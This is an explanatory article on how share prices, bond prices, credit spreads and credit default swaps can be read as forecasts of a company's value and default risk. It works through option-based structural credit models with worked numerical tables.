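# Share prices and bond prices as forecasts of a company's future

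## What a share price and a bond price each measure

A company can raise money from investors by selling shares, which are part-ownership of the business, or bonds, which are loans to the company. The company promises a bondholder regular interest, usually at a fixed rate called the coupon, and repayment of a set sum, the face value, on a set date. Investors can trade both shares and bonds for years after the company first sells them. Both prices move with news about the company, so investors, journalists and economists often read them as forecasts. How well the prices work as forecasts depends on what shareholders and bondholders stand to receive.

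### The order of payment

While a company prospers, it pays its lenders what it promised and the rest belongs to its shareholders. If it fails, the law sets the order in which claims are paid. The US Supreme Court summarised the American order in *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding* (2017). Secured creditors, who hold a claim on particular property such as a building, take the proceeds of that property. Certain tax and wage claims come next, then general unsecured creditors, including most holders of ordinary corporate bonds. Shareholders come last and receive nothing until everyone above them has been paid in full, so in practice they tend to get nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned in an *Investor Bulletin* (2015) that a bankrupt company's old shares usually end up worthless even if the business survives, because the creditors usually receive the new shares in settlement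 of their debts.

Shareholders have one protection, limited liability. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, stockholders are not personally liable for the company's debts unless its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. A shareholder can therefore lose the whole price of the share, but normally no more than that.

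The newsletter Capital Gains, in *When Does a Bond Act Like a Stock?*, reduces the arrangement to a company with a single debt: one bond, paying no interest, that promises $1 million in a year. If the business is then worth $900,000, the bondholder takes all of it and the shares are worth zero. If it is worth $1.5 million, the bondholder takes $1 million and the shareholders $500,000. At $10 million the bondholder still takes $1 million. Write V for the value of the business on the repayment date and F for the face value of the debt, and the two payoffs are:

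- lenders receive the smaller of V and F;
- shareholders receive V − F, or zero if V is below F.

Shareholders receive any value above F, and lenders bear any shortfall below it. A share therefore pays off like an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Real companies owe interest along the way and have several layers of debt, with senior lenders paid before junior ones. Each layer still works like the single bond, in that its payoff is capped and it takes losses only after the layers below it are wiped out.

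### From the whole business to one share

Suppose a company has 10 million shares and owes $100 million, due in one year without interest. Three things may happen to the business in that year. For simplicity, assume investors demand a 5% return on every investment, however risky.

| Chance | Business worth in a year | Lenders receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,000m | $100m | $1,900m |
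| 60% | $300m | $100m | $200m |
| 30% | $60m | $60m | $0 |
| Expected value | $398m | $88m | $310m |
| Value today, discounted at 5% | $379m | $84m | $295m |

The bottom row shows quantities that people often confuse when they discuss a company's "value". The *asset value*, what the whole business is worth, is $379 million. The *equity value*, also called market capitalisation, is $295 million, and is usually what journalists mean when they report what a company is worth. The *share price* is the equity value divided by the 10 million shares, or $29.52. The debt is worth the remaining $84 million, which is less than its face value of $100 million because lenders may not be repaid in full.

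A share price is therefore the total value that investors expect to remain after debts, discounted to today and divided by the number of shares. It is an average over outcomes and may be far from any likely outcome. In the most probable case above, a share ends the year worth $20, and a buyer at $29.52 loses money in nine cases out of ten. The price is still fair because the share is worth $190 in the tenth case, which accounts for about 61% of the value of the shares and about 11% of the value of the debt.

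If the best outcome doubles to $4,000 million and nothing else changes, the share price rises to $48.57. The value of the debt does not change, because its holders were already going to receive their $100 million in that case. A company's shares can therefore rise sharply while its bonds stay still, even when the two groups of investors agree.

Shares have no repayment date, so the calculation for a real company runs over the payments that shareholders can expect in all future years. The division by the number of shares stays, and that number can change. After a company issues new shares,

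new share price = (old equity value + cash raised) ÷ (old shares + new shares).

If the company above gives 1 million new shares to its staff for nothing, the same $295 million is spread over 11 million shares, and the value of each falls from $29.52 to $26.84, an effect called dilution. If the company instead sells those shares at $29.52, the cash it receives offsets the extra claims and the share price doesn't change. If it sells them at $20, the price falls to $28.66. Growth in equity value is therefore a poor measure of what shareholders earn. A company that doubles its share count by selling stock at the market price doubles its equity value that day, but its existing shareholders are no richer. An investor might correctly foresee a business growing tenfold and still earn much less than tenfold on a share if the business had to sell a lot of new stock to achieve that growth.

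### Price, yield and credit spread

Bond traders usually quote a price per 100 of face value, so a bond at 84 costs 84% of what the company has promised to repay. Because bonds differ in coupon and in length, investors compare them by *yield to maturity*: the single discount rate at which all the promised payments add up to today's price. For a bond that pays a coupon C once a year and 100 after T years, the yield y solves

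price = C/(1+y) + C/(1+y)² + … + (C+100)/(1+y)ᵀ.

A bond's yield rises when its price falls. Yield is calculated as if every promised payment will arrive, so it overstates what a lender can expect to earn from a shaky borrower. The company in the table promises $100 million for debt worth $83.8 million today, a yield of 19.3%. Its lenders' expected return is still the example's original 5%, because they lose money in some cases.

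Part of any bond's yield has nothing to do with the borrower, since even a safe government pays interest. Subtracting the yield of a government bond of the same maturity leaves the *credit spread*, usually stated in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). *How Bond and Stock Prices Combine to Influence Corporate Investment*, in the UCLA Anderson Review, describes a sample of 1,161 US companies outside finance and utilities between 1984 and 2018. The third with the safest debt had spreads of 147 basis points or less, and the riskiest third had spreads of 326 or more.

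The subtraction matters because a bond's price can collapse without anyone worrying about default. As another SEC *Investor Bulletin* explains, prices of fixed-rate bonds fall when market interest rates rise, and this applies even to US Treasury bonds. Long bonds with low coupons fall furthest. Take a company that borrowed when rates were low, and whose bond has a 2.5% coupon and 25 years left to run. With government yields at 1.5% and a credit spread of 100 basis points, the bond yields 2.5% and trades at 100. Two different misfortunes could befall it:

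| | Government yield | Credit spread | Bond's yield | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.5% | 100 basis points | 2.5% | 100 |
| Interest rates rise | 5.0% | 100 basis points | 6.0% | 55 |
| Lenders fear default | 1.5% | 400 basis points | 5.5% | 60 |

The company whose credit has not changed has the lower bond price. After rates rose to 5%, even a government bond with the same coupon and maturity would trade at about 65. Someone who saw the corporate bond at 55 cents on the dollar and concluded that investors expected a bankruptcy would be badly wrong, and ranking the two cases by price would reverse their order of default risk.

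Investors can quickly estimate the effect of interest rates on a bond's price with a number called duration. According to FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, a bond's price generally falls by a percentage equal to its duration for each percentage point that rates rise, and rises by the same percentage for each point that they fall. The bond above has a duration of about 18 at the start, so the rule gives a loss of about 18% for the first one-point rise in rates, while the exact calculation gives 16.5%. The rule overstates the loss by more for larger rises.

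The credit spread is a better but rough sign of investors' fear of default. Berd (2009), in *A Guide to Modeling Credit Term Structures*, calls the simple yield spread "rather useless" for careful valuation because it ignores factors such as a bond's coupon, its price level and the uncertainty of its payments. The price matters because a bankrupt company's bondholders generally claim the face value, whatever they paid. If they recover 40 per 100 of face value, an investor who bought at 100 loses 60, while one who bought at 55 loses only 15. The cheaper bond needs less extra yield to compensate for the same chance of default, so its spread can understate the risk. Berd finds that the errors are minor for sound companies' bonds trading near face value but grow quickly as default approaches. Traders quote distressed companies' bonds by price instead of spread, and the useful comparison is then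 between that price and what creditors might recover.

### From a spread to a probability of default

A *credit default swap* (CDS) avoids some of these complications. The buyer of this contract pays a yearly premium, and if a named company defaults, the seller covers the loss on an agreed face value of its bonds. According to *Credit Default Swaps*, University of Oxford lecture notes that follow a textbook by John Hull, an auction after the default establishes what the bonds are worth as a fraction of face value. That fraction is the recovery rate, R, and the seller pays the remaining 1 − R. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the recovery rate was 8.625%, so sellers owed about 91 cents for each dollar they had insured. Buyers need not own any of the bonds, so they can use a CDS to bet on default as well as to insure against it.

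The CDS premium and the credit spread should be roughly equal. In the Oxford example, an investor buys a five-year bond yielding 7% and pays 2% a year for a CDS on the same company. The remaining 5% carries almost no default risk, so it should be close to the risk-free rate. If it were much higher, traders could borrow money, buy both the bond and the CDS, and keep the difference.

We can convert a premium into a default probability in three steps. Let s be the yearly premium per dollar insured, and let p be the chance that the company defaults during the year.

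1. The seller collects s.
2. With probability p the seller pays out 1 − R, so the expected payout is p × (1 − R).
3. At a fair price the two are equal: s = p × (1 − R). Hence p = s ÷ (1 − R).

A CDS at 200 basis points, with an assumed recovery rate of 40%, implies a yearly default probability of 0.02 ÷ 0.60, or about 3.3%. At that constant rate, the company's chance of surviving five years is e^(−0.0333 × 5), or 84.6%, so its five-year default probability is about 15%. Multiplying the yearly probability by five would overstate the risk, because a company can default only once under the same contract.

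The shortcut is more accurate when default is unlikely. For a company with a 2% yearly chance of default and 40% recovery, it gives a premium of 120 basis points. The Oxford notes calculate the premium year by year, discounting each payment at 5% and allowing for a part-payment of premium in the year of default, and get 124. For the company in the first table, which has a 60% recovery rate and a bond spread of 14.3 percentage points, the formula gives a 36% chance of default, compared with the actual 30%.

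The recovery rate is the less reliable input, because nobody knows it until after the default. At a premium of 200 basis points, a recovery rate of 20% implies a yearly default probability of 2.5%, and a recovery rate of 60% implies 5%. The premium determines only the product of the probability of default and the resulting loss. The 40% recovery rate used in such calculations is an assumption, and any "market-implied" probability of default depends on a similar one.

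### Risk-neutral probability

The 15%, like every probability worked out from a price, is a *risk-neutral probability*. Teaching notes from MIT, *Martingales, risk neutral probability, and Black-Scholes option pricing*, explain the term with a basketball player about to take a free throw. If a contract that pays $1 when the shot goes in costs 75 cents, the risk-neutral probability of a successful shot is 75%. When the payment comes later, the definition adjusts for interest by dividing the price of $1 paid only if the event happens by the price of $1 paid for certain. If $1 paid for certain in a year costs 95 cents, and $1 paid in a year only if a company has defaulted costs 19 cents, the risk-neutral probability of default is 19 ÷ 95, or 20%.

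For a free throw, this is probably close to what informed people believe, because few bettors need money more when the shot misses. That reason doesn't apply to default. The MIT notes describe an economy that everyone thinks is equally likely to boom or slump. A contract that pays a dollar in a boom will cost less than one that pays a dollar in a slump, because people need the money more in a slump. Ignoring interest, the prices might be 45 and 55 cents, so the risk-neutral probability of a slump would be 55% even though everyone thinks it is 50%. The difference comes from the risk premium, the extra expected return that investors demand for bearing risk.

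Companies default more often in slumps, so insurance against default tends to cost more than the chance of default alone would justify. Risk-neutral default probabilities therefore tend to exceed actual default rates, sometimes by a wide margin. *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums*, by Hull, Predescu and White, reports that for a seven-year bond with an A credit rating, the probability implied by the price was almost ten times the historical one. Investors' reluctance to bear risk also lowers share prices, because shares mostly pay off in good times. Both kinds of price still equal the expected future value, calculated with risk-neutral probabilities and discounted at the risk-free rate. The MIT notes give this rule for a share that pays no dividend. The 10%, 60% and 30% in the first table are risk-neutral probabilities. A forecaster who knew the company well and had no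 money at stake would probably put the chance of failure below 30%.

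## How a wider spread of outcomes raises share value and lowers bond value

Two hypothetical companies each owe $10 billion, and this example ignores interest and risk premiums. When the debt falls due, the first company will certainly be worth $109 billion, while the second has a 10% chance of being worth $1,000 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing.

After paying its lenders, the first company will have $99 billion left for shareholders. The second offers its shareholders a 10% chance of $990 billion, which is also worth $99 billion. But the first company's bonds are worth 100 cents on the dollar, while the second's are worth 10 cents. An investor who followed only the shares could not tell which company is certain to survive and which will probably fail.

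The asset values in this example differ slightly, at $109 billion and $100 billion. To isolate the effect of risk, suppose instead that a company owes $100 million and its business has an expected value of $200 million, with two equally likely outcomes. Only the gap between the outcomes changes from row to row. Amounts here and below are in millions of dollars.

| Business ends up worth | Shareholders receive | Equity value | Lenders receive | Value of debt |
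|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 or 220 | 80 or 120 | 100 | 100 either way | 100 |
| 100 or 300 | 0 or 200 | 100 | 100 either way | 100 |
| 60 or 340 | 0 or 240 | 120 | 60 or 100 | 80 |
| 20 or 380 | 0 or 280 | 140 | 20 or 100 | 60 |

The gap between the outcomes grows fivefold from the first row to the second, but neither the shares nor the bonds change in value, because the lenders still get all their money in both outcomes. Widening the gap further pushes the bad outcome below 100, and the lenders bear the shortfall. Shareholders already get nothing in the bad outcome, so they lose no more there, and they keep all of the gain in the good outcome.

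As before, V is the final value of the business and F is the face value of its debt. Shareholders receive max(V − F, 0) and lenders receive min(V, F). A graph of the shareholders' payoff is flat at zero until V reaches F and then climbs, so it is convex. A straight line between two points on a convex curve never runs below the curve, so the average payoff over several outcomes is at least as large as the payoff at the average outcome. If F is 100 and the outcomes are 20 and 380, the shareholders' average payoff is 140, while a business worth exactly 200 would leave them 100. The lenders' payoff climbs first and then goes flat, so it is concave, and their average payoff is at most the payoff at the average outcome. In this example they receive 60 on average, compared with 100 if the business is worth exactly 200.

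Since the two payoffs always add up to V, one quantity accounts for both changes. Call it the expected shortfall: the average of F − V over all outcomes, counting zero whenever V is above F. Then, still ignoring interest,

- value of debt = F − expected shortfall;
- equity value = asset value − F + expected shortfall.

In the last row of the table, the shortfall is 80 half the time, so on average lenders lose 40 and shareholders gain 40.

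### The option model

Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, worked out how to price an option and applied the result to companies. In their description, the bondholders in effect own the company's assets and have given the shareholders a call option, which is the right to buy the assets back for the face value of the debt. More risk in the underlying asset increases the possible gain while the possible loss stays limited, as Krainer (1998) explains in *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics*.

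Merton (1974), in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, developed the application to bonds, and the standard version of the model is named after him. He later described the lender's side in an interview with Mitchell (2004), in *A Model Mind*. If the US government guaranteed a risky company's debt, that debt would be as safe as the government's own. Risky debt is therefore worth the same as safe debt minus the value of the guarantee, and anyone who buys a corporate bond is both lending money and insuring the company's assets. The insurance is a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price, which pays the shortfall if the assets are worth less than the debt.

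Investors can price these options without knowing the odds, because they can combine a company's bonds and shares in proportions that cancel the risk. Fischer Black outlined this reasoning in a lecture, *How to Use the Option Formula in Pricing Corporate Bonds*. Suppose the shares and bonds of the company that will be worth 20 or 380 together cost 200 today. An investor buys all the bonds and sells short two-sevenths of the shares, which means borrowing those shares, selling them and buying them back later to return them.

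1. In the good outcome the bonds pay 100 and the borrowed shares cost 80 to buy back, which leaves 20.
2. In the bad outcome the bonds pay 20 and the shares cost nothing, which again leaves 20.
3. The position carries no risk, so with interest at zero it must cost 20 to set up. Otherwise traders could make a certain profit.
4. Only one pair of prices meets that condition and also adds up to 200: shares at 140 and bonds at 60.

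Suppose investors think the good outcome has a 60% chance. The expected value of the business is then 236, and its price is only 200 because investors want a premium for bearing risk. The shares are still worth 140. Risk premiums affect the price of the whole business, but once that price is fixed, they don't affect how it is split between shares and bonds.

The example with two outcomes is a simplification. Black and Scholes let the value change continuously, with investors adjusting their proportions as it moves. The resulting model rests on a long list of assumptions. Some concern the company:

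- It has a single debt, which pays no interest and falls due on one date, and it cannot default before then.
- Until that date it pays no dividends and takes on no more debt.
- If it cannot repay in full, lenders take over the business without legal or other costs, and shareholders get nothing.
- There are no taxes.

The rest concern asset value and markets:

- Asset value moves without sudden jumps, and its volatility is constant. Its value at any later date then follows a lognormal distribution, which cannot fall below zero and has a long upper tail.
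- The risk-free interest rate is constant, and investors know it.
- Investors can trade at every moment without cost, sell short freely, and borrow and lend at the risk-free rate.
- They agree about asset volatility, though they may disagree about the expected return.

In a later paper, *On the Pricing of Contingent Claims and the Modigliani-Miller Theorem* (1977), Merton called continuous trading and the smooth movement of asset value the critical assumptions, and described the constant interest rate and most of the other market assumptions as conveniences. The assumptions about the company can also fail in real cases. In his lecture, Black mentions Equity Funding, a troubled company whose shareholders looked likely to receive something even though it probably could not repay its bondholders in full.

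Let V₀ be the asset value today, T the years until the debt falls due, r the risk-free rate and σ the asset volatility. N(d) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below d. The formulas, which Crouhy, Galai and Wiener (2019), in *Contingent Claims Analysis in Corporate Finance*, set out in an equivalent form, are:

- equity value = V₀N(d₁) − Fe^(−rT)N(d₂);
- value of the put = Fe^(−rT)N(−d₂) − V₀N(−d₁);
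- value of debt = Fe^(−rT) − value of the put;
- credit spread = −(1/T) × ln(value of debt ÷ Fe^(−rT)),

where d₁ = [ln(V₀/F) + (r + σ²/2)T] ÷ σ√T and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. The term Fe^(−rT) is what the debt would be worth if repayment were certain, and N(−d₂) is the risk-neutral probability of default.

Suppose a business is worth 200 and owes 100 in five years, and the interest rate is zero. At an asset volatility of 20%, σ√T is 0.447, d₁ is 1.774 and d₂ is 1.326. The equity is worth 200 × 0.9619 − 100 × 0.9076, or 101.6, which leaves 98.4 for the debt. The other rows repeat this calculation with higher volatilities.

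| Asset volatility | Equity value | Value of debt | Credit spread, percentage points | Risk-neutral probability of default | Median value of the business after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 101.6 | 98.4 | 0.3 | 9% | 181 |
| 40% | 115.0 | 85.0 | 3.2 | 37% | 134 |
| 60% | 132.6 | 67.4 | 7.9 | 56% | 81 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the shares gain about 30% and the bonds lose nearly a third, although the business is worth 200 throughout. The last column helps to explain why. The lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, so when volatility rises and the average stays constant, a few very large outcomes hold the average up while the typical outcome falls. At 60% volatility the median outcome is 81, which is not enough to repay the debt. The shares are then more likely than not to end up worthless, yet they are worth more than they were at lower volatility. If volatility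 kept rising, the shares would eventually account for almost all of the business's value.

Shares are also more volatile than the company's assets. Equity volatility equals asset volatility multiplied by V₀N(d₁) and divided by the equity value, which gives about 38% in the top row and 80% in the bottom row.

The default probabilities in the table are risk-neutral. To estimate the actual probability, Crouhy and colleagues replace the risk-free rate in d₂ with the return investors expect on the company's assets. If that return is 5% a year, the 9% in the top row falls to 3%. The credit spreads are only illustrative because, according to the review *Structural Credit Risk Models*, structural models tend to produce spreads far below those on actual bonds.

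Black points out that, given the value of a business, the discount on its bonds depends on its total variability, which includes risks specific to the company. A drug company whose future depends on a single trial may have little exposure to the wider economy, but its lenders still face a large chance of default. Risks that hit all companies at once, which investors cannot avoid by holding many different bonds, also influence what investors will pay for the business as a whole.

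### Growth and risk together

News can change the average outcome, the range of outcomes, or both. The next table shows the same company with its asset value raised to 250, with its volatility raised to 60%, and with both changes.

| Asset value | Asset volatility | Equity value | Value of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 101.6 | 98.4 |
| 250 | 20% | 150.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 60% | 132.6 | 67.4 |
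| 250 | 60% | 177.5 | 72.5 |

A rise in asset value alone raises the value of both the shares and the bonds. Lenders get only about 1 of the extra 50, because they were already likely to get their money back. If volatility had been 40% throughout, they would have gained more than 4. A rise in volatility alone creates no value but moves 31 from lenders to shareholders.

The last row shows what might happen when a company makes a large and promising bet. The business gains 50 in value, while the shares gain 76, or 75%, and the bonds lose 26, or a quarter. This can happen even when shareholders and lenders agree completely about the company's prospects. Volatility triples in this example, but a smaller increase would also hurt the lenders. With asset value at 250, they are worse off than at the start once volatility passes about 24%.

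The terms of the shares and bonds can also move their prices in opposite directions. The economist J. B. Long objected to Merton's 1974 paper, arguing that bond prices might depend on anything, even the price of beer. Merton replied in 1977 that, for a given asset value, the price of beer could matter only by changing the volatility, the interest rate or the terms of the claims. Black and Scholes show how much those terms can matter with the extreme case of a company that sells everything it owns and pays the proceeds to shareholders as a dividend, which makes the bonds worthless.

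A smaller dividend works in the same way. If the company in the top row, with its volatility of 20%, pays out 50 of its 200, the bonds fall from 98.4 to 94.6. Shareholders then have 50 in cash and shares worth 55.4, a total of 105.4, compared with 101.6 before. Shareholders also gain at the bondholders' expense if the company issues new debt that ranks equally with the existing bonds and uses the money to buy back shares. Black and Scholes note that prices should react when such a change becomes certain, which may be well before it takes place. The share price would therefore rise and the bond price fall on the news, even though the prospects of the business had not changed. They add that the effect of a change in dividend policy is normally very small.

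### Why shareholders may prefer riskier projects

If a wider range of outcomes benefits shareholders, they have a reason to seek one. Jensen and Meckling (1976) compare an owner with heavy debts to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose very little of their own. They observe that nobody would lend $100 million to a company whose owner had put in $10,000.

In one argument, an owner can choose between two projects that cost the same and have the same market value, but one is riskier. The owner sells bonds to lenders by promising to choose the safer project, then chooses the riskier one. The bonds lose value and the owner's shares gain the same amount.

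Shareholders may gain from choosing a risky project even when it is the worse investment. Suppose a company owes 100 and can choose between a safe project that will be worth 180 or 220 and a risky one that will be worth 20 or 340, with equal chances. The safe project is worth 200 on average and the risky one 180. But after the debt is repaid, the safe project leaves shareholders with 100 on average, while the risky one leaves them with 0 or 240, an average of 120. Shareholders gain 20 from the switch, even though the total value falls by 20, because the average repayment to lenders falls from 100 to 60.

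If nothing stops the owner from switching to the riskier project, lenders will expect the switch and pay only 60 for bonds with a face value of 100. The owner then has 60 in cash and shares worth 120, a total of 180, but would have had 200 after a believable promise to take the safe project. Jensen and Meckling conclude that lenders who correctly anticipate the owner's behaviour do not lose, and that the owner bears the cost of the worse project. A bond's price should therefore fall when investors learn of more risk than they had allowed for, since the risk-taking they expected had already lowered the price at which the company sold the bond.

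The owner therefore has good reason to accept covenants, which are restrictive promises written into the debt contract. If lenders in the example could enforce the safe project by spending 2 on monitoring, they would pay 98 for the bonds and the owner would end up with 198. Covenants commonly limit dividends and further borrowing, or require the company to keep a minimum of working capital. Bradley and Roberts (2015), who examined corporate loan agreements, treat covenants and yields as parts of one bargain, each affecting the other. A low credit spread may thus result partly from a strict contract as well as from a sound business.

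No contract can rule out every risky decision. Jensen and Meckling argue that fully protecting lenders would require covenants on most aspects of the company's operations, and that lenders would almost have to manage the company themselves. The covenants would also block some good decisions.

Fama and Miller, in a 1972 textbook that Jensen and Meckling quote, thought the conflict between shareholders and bondholders was probably unimportant in practice, since investments that add value usually also make a company better able to pay its debts. Jensen and Meckling answered that this was a question for evidence. In a later theoretical study, Leland (1998) put the two motives into one model, with tax advantages to borrowing and costs of default. The opportunity to take more risk raised credit spreads and reduced borrowing, but its cost was fairly small in the cases he considered. Companies in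 the model also chose to hedge (reduce their risks) even when they had made no binding promise to do so. Shareholders gain from risk when everything else is equal, but a company that would lose tax savings and pay heavy costs in a default also has a reason to limit risk.

### Default before the debt falls due

In Merton's model, the value of a company's assets can fall far below its debts and recover, because lenders can't act until the repayment date. Black and Cox (1976), in *Valuing Corporate Securities*, allowed for a safety covenant that lets lenders take over as soon as asset value falls to a set level. The shares then become an option that expires early if the assets fall that far.

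A covenant that lets lenders take over early greatly weakens the effect of volatility. In the earlier example, a company worth 200 owes 100 in five years, with volatility at 60% and interest at zero. Without a covenant, its debt is worth 67.4. If lenders can take over when asset value reaches 60, the debt is worth 75.1. If they can take over at 100, it is worth the full 100, because asset value moves smoothly in the model and lenders always step in while there is just enough to repay them. The bonds are then safe even though the risk-neutral probability of default is about 80%, up from 56% without the covenant. They would not be safe if asset value could collapse suddenly or legal costs were heavy.

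Black gave a practical version in another lecture, *More on the Pricing of Corporate Bonds*. A company worth $100 million must pay its lenders $50 million now, and its later debts are worth $60 million. If it may sell half its assets to make the payment, lenders get their $50 million and a claim on what remains, but some of what remains belongs to shareholders. If the contract forbids such sales, the company has to raise the money by issuing shares, which it can't do because all its shares together would be worth only $40 million after the payment. It defaults, and the lenders take all $100 million. Black assumed that bankruptcy cost nothing, and on that basis said he was astonished at banks that waived interest for troubled borrowers.

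Leland's 1994 model gives the decision to the shareholders. He (2019), in *Dynamic Capital Structure and Related Models*, identifies this choice of when to default as its main departure from earlier work. The debt pays interest indefinitely. When the business cannot cover a payment, shareholders can put in more money to keep their claim alive, and they go on doing so until the shares are worth nothing even with the payment made. Leland derived a formula for the asset value at which they stop. With no taxes and no payouts from the company's assets, it is

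default point = C ÷ (r + σ²/2),

where C is the yearly interest bill. Take a bill of 5 and a risk-free rate of 5%, so that the debt would be worth 100 if it were safe. At 20% volatility shareholders give up when asset value falls to 71. At 60% they hold on until it reaches 22, because a recovery large enough to reward them is more likely. Lenders suffer twice, from the wider range of outcomes and from the delay. If default itself costs nothing and the business is worth 200, the rise in volatility cuts the value of the debt from 98 to 58 and lifts the shares from 102 to 142.

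Delaying default can also help lenders when default is costly and close. Suppose a company has assets worth 75, and bankruptcy would destroy half the value of the business. Raising volatility from 20% to 25% lowers the default point from 71 to 62. The debt rises in value from 43 to 50, and the shares rise from 0.3 to 3. Both gain because expected bankruptcy costs fall. So when a company is close to default, a small increase in volatility can raise the value of both its bonds and its shares, rather than moving value from lenders to shareholders.

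Chen and Kou (2009) compared credit spreads with the equity volatility implied by the prices of options on a company's shares. The two generally move together in models that take the default point as given, but may not when shareholders choose the default point and asset value can jump.

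## What the two prices together can and cannot reveal

Merton's formulas use the value and volatility of a business to calculate the values of its shares and debt. Investors usually know the prices and want to work backwards to the value and volatility of the business.

### Solving the Merton model backwards

Two prices are enough for an investor who accepts the model. For example, the company that owes 100 in five years, with interest at zero, might have shares worth 115 in total and debt worth 85.

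1. The asset value is the sum of the two, or 200.
2. Equity value rises steadily with asset volatility, so only one volatility fits. Trying different values gives 40%, as in the earlier table.
3. With an asset value of 200 and a volatility of 40%, the risk-neutral probability of default is 37%.

This calculation requires the market value of all the company's debt, which may include bank loans that nobody trades. *Merton's Model, Credit Risk, and Volatility Skews* (Hull, Nelken and White, 2003) points out that even published bond prices are often only indications, not firm offers. A common variant therefore replaces the value of the debt with equity volatility, which anyone can estimate from past share prices. The investor then finds the asset value and asset volatility that satisfy two earlier formulas, one for equity value and one linking equity volatility to asset volatility.

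*The Merton model*, an online textbook chapter, solves an example from John Hull's textbook. A company has an equity value of 3, an equity volatility of 80% and debt of 10 due in a year, and the interest rate is 5%. Treating the debt as safe gives a rough first guess of 12.51 for the asset value and 19.2% for the asset volatility. A computer then adjusts both numbers until the model reproduces the equity value and equity volatility, which happens at 12.40 and 21.2%. The resulting risk-neutral probability of default is 12.7%.

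The debt must then be worth 12.40 − 3, or 9.40, compared with 9.51 if it were safe. That is a credit spread of about 124 basis points. Such a small spread is consistent with a 12.7% chance of default only because lenders in the model recover about 90% of what they are owed. Someone who assumed the usual 40% recovery would infer from the same spread that the chance of default is about 2%.

The inputs are also uncertain. Hull and his co-authors estimated equity volatility from the latest 40 daily returns, and note that a longer period would give a more accurate but less timely figure. In *Separate Risk from Optionality*, Wu and Xu solve the equations every month for listed American companies. They treat each company's debts as one payment due at their average maturity, and let asset volatility change from month to month, although the model assumes it is constant. They use the model to summarise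 what a company's shares and bonds are exposed to, and do not take it literally.

### Many futures fit the same prices

Merton's model gives a single answer because it assumes that asset value follows a lognormal distribution, so only the distribution's average and width remain to be found. Without that assumption, a share price alone reveals very little about the range of outcomes. In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum discussion started by the user titotal, one commenter argued that a high valuation of the AI company OpenAI could mean that it would almost certainly be fairly profitable, with almost no chance of soon building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). It could equally mean that OpenAI would probably disappoint but had a one in a thousand chance of building it. The commenter concluded that people were "stuck with our own judgment".

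A bond price would help separate those two cases. If the company had substantial debts, its bonds would be nearly safe in the first case and nearly worthless in the second. But many possibilities would remain. For example, the earlier company's shares are worth $99 billion, and its $10 billion of debt is worth only $1 billion. If we again ignore interest and risk premiums, each future in this table fits both prices.

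| What the business ends up worth, $bn | Chance of default | Chance of $1,000bn or more | Lenders' recovery rate in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 1,000; 90% of nothing | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 5% chance of 1,990; 5% of 10; 90% of nothing | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| 5% chance of 1,990; 95% of about 0.53 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Lognormal distribution, as in Merton's model | 94% | 0.4% | 4% |

In the second row, shareholders have a 5% chance of $1,980 billion, which is worth $99 billion. Lenders have a 10% chance of full repayment, which is worth $1 billion.

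Default is very likely in all four futures, but the chance of a trillion-dollar business ranges from 10% to 0.4%. The lognormal version has the lowest chance because it needs a very high volatility, about 190% a year if the debt is due in five years, to make the debt so cheap. At that volatility, most of its value comes from a few outcomes far above a trillion dollars, and its median outcome is a business worth about $14 million.

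The debt price does set one firm limit. If the chance of full repayment were above 10%, repayment alone would make the debt worth more than $1 billion. The chance of default is therefore at least 90%, and the recovery rate determines how much higher it is:

default probability = (1 − value of debt ÷ face value) ÷ (1 − recovery rate).

Estimating a company's default probability from its bond price gives too low a result if the method assumes that lenders recover nothing when they would in fact recover something. A bond trading at 84 implies a 16% chance of default if lenders would recover nothing, and about 27% if they would recover 40%. *The Little Book of Valuation* describes a method that makes this assumption, but wrongly warns that it makes the result too high.

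More prices do not necessarily reveal why a company is at risk. Brigo, Morini and Tarenghi (2009), in *Credit Calibration with Structural Models*, fitted two models to CDS premiums on Lehman Brothers from 12 September 2008, at five maturities from one to ten years. In the first model, the company defaults when its asset value falls to 40% of its expected level, and matching the one-year premium requires a volatility of 62% in the first year. The second model allows for doubt about what Lehman's assets and debts were worth. It gives equal chances to a default point at 40% and one at 84%, and requires a volatility of only about 20%. Both models match all five premiums exactly and put the chance of surviving five years at about 59%, but the first implies that the value of the business was swinging wildly, while the second implies that the business may already have been close to failure.

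### What the shares would be worth if the company survived

If shares are worth nothing after a default, all of today's equity value comes from the futures in which the company survives. This gives a simple formula:

equity value if it survives = equity value today ÷ (1 − default probability).

A company with an equity value of $40 billion and a 60% chance of default must be worth $100 billion to its shareholders, on average, if it survives. Someone who expects the surviving company's shares to be worth only $70 billion should think that the shares are too expensive or that the 60% estimate is too high.

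The formula also helps in comparing a market price with an analyst's valuation. According to *The Little Book of Valuation*, most valuations based on forecast cash flows assume the company will survive, though this assumption is often unstated. An analyst's valuation of $100 billion and a market value of $40 billion may therefore rest on the same forecast.

The correction matters only when default is a serious possibility. The finance magazine IFR reported five-year default probabilities, derived from CDS prices, of 4% for the chipmaker Nvidia and 48% for the cloud computing company CoreWeave. Dividing each company's equity value by its chance of survival raises Nvidia's by about 4% and nearly doubles CoreWeave's.

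The result depends on several assumptions.

The calculation assumes that shares are worthless in default. Hurd and Zhou (2018), in *Two-factor capital structure models for equity and credit*, call this a plausible simplification because shares usually trade near zero for a while after a default. If shareholders of the $40 billion company expected to keep $5 billion in a default, the implied value of their shares on survival would be $92.5 billion instead of $100 billion.

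The estimated value on survival assumes that the default probability is right, and that probability depends on the assumed recovery rate. With a recovery rate of 40%, a CDS premium of about 1,100 basis points implies a 60% chance of default within five years. With a recovery rate of 20%, the chance is 50% and the value on survival is $80 billion. With a recovery rate of 60%, the chance is 75% and the value is $158 billion.

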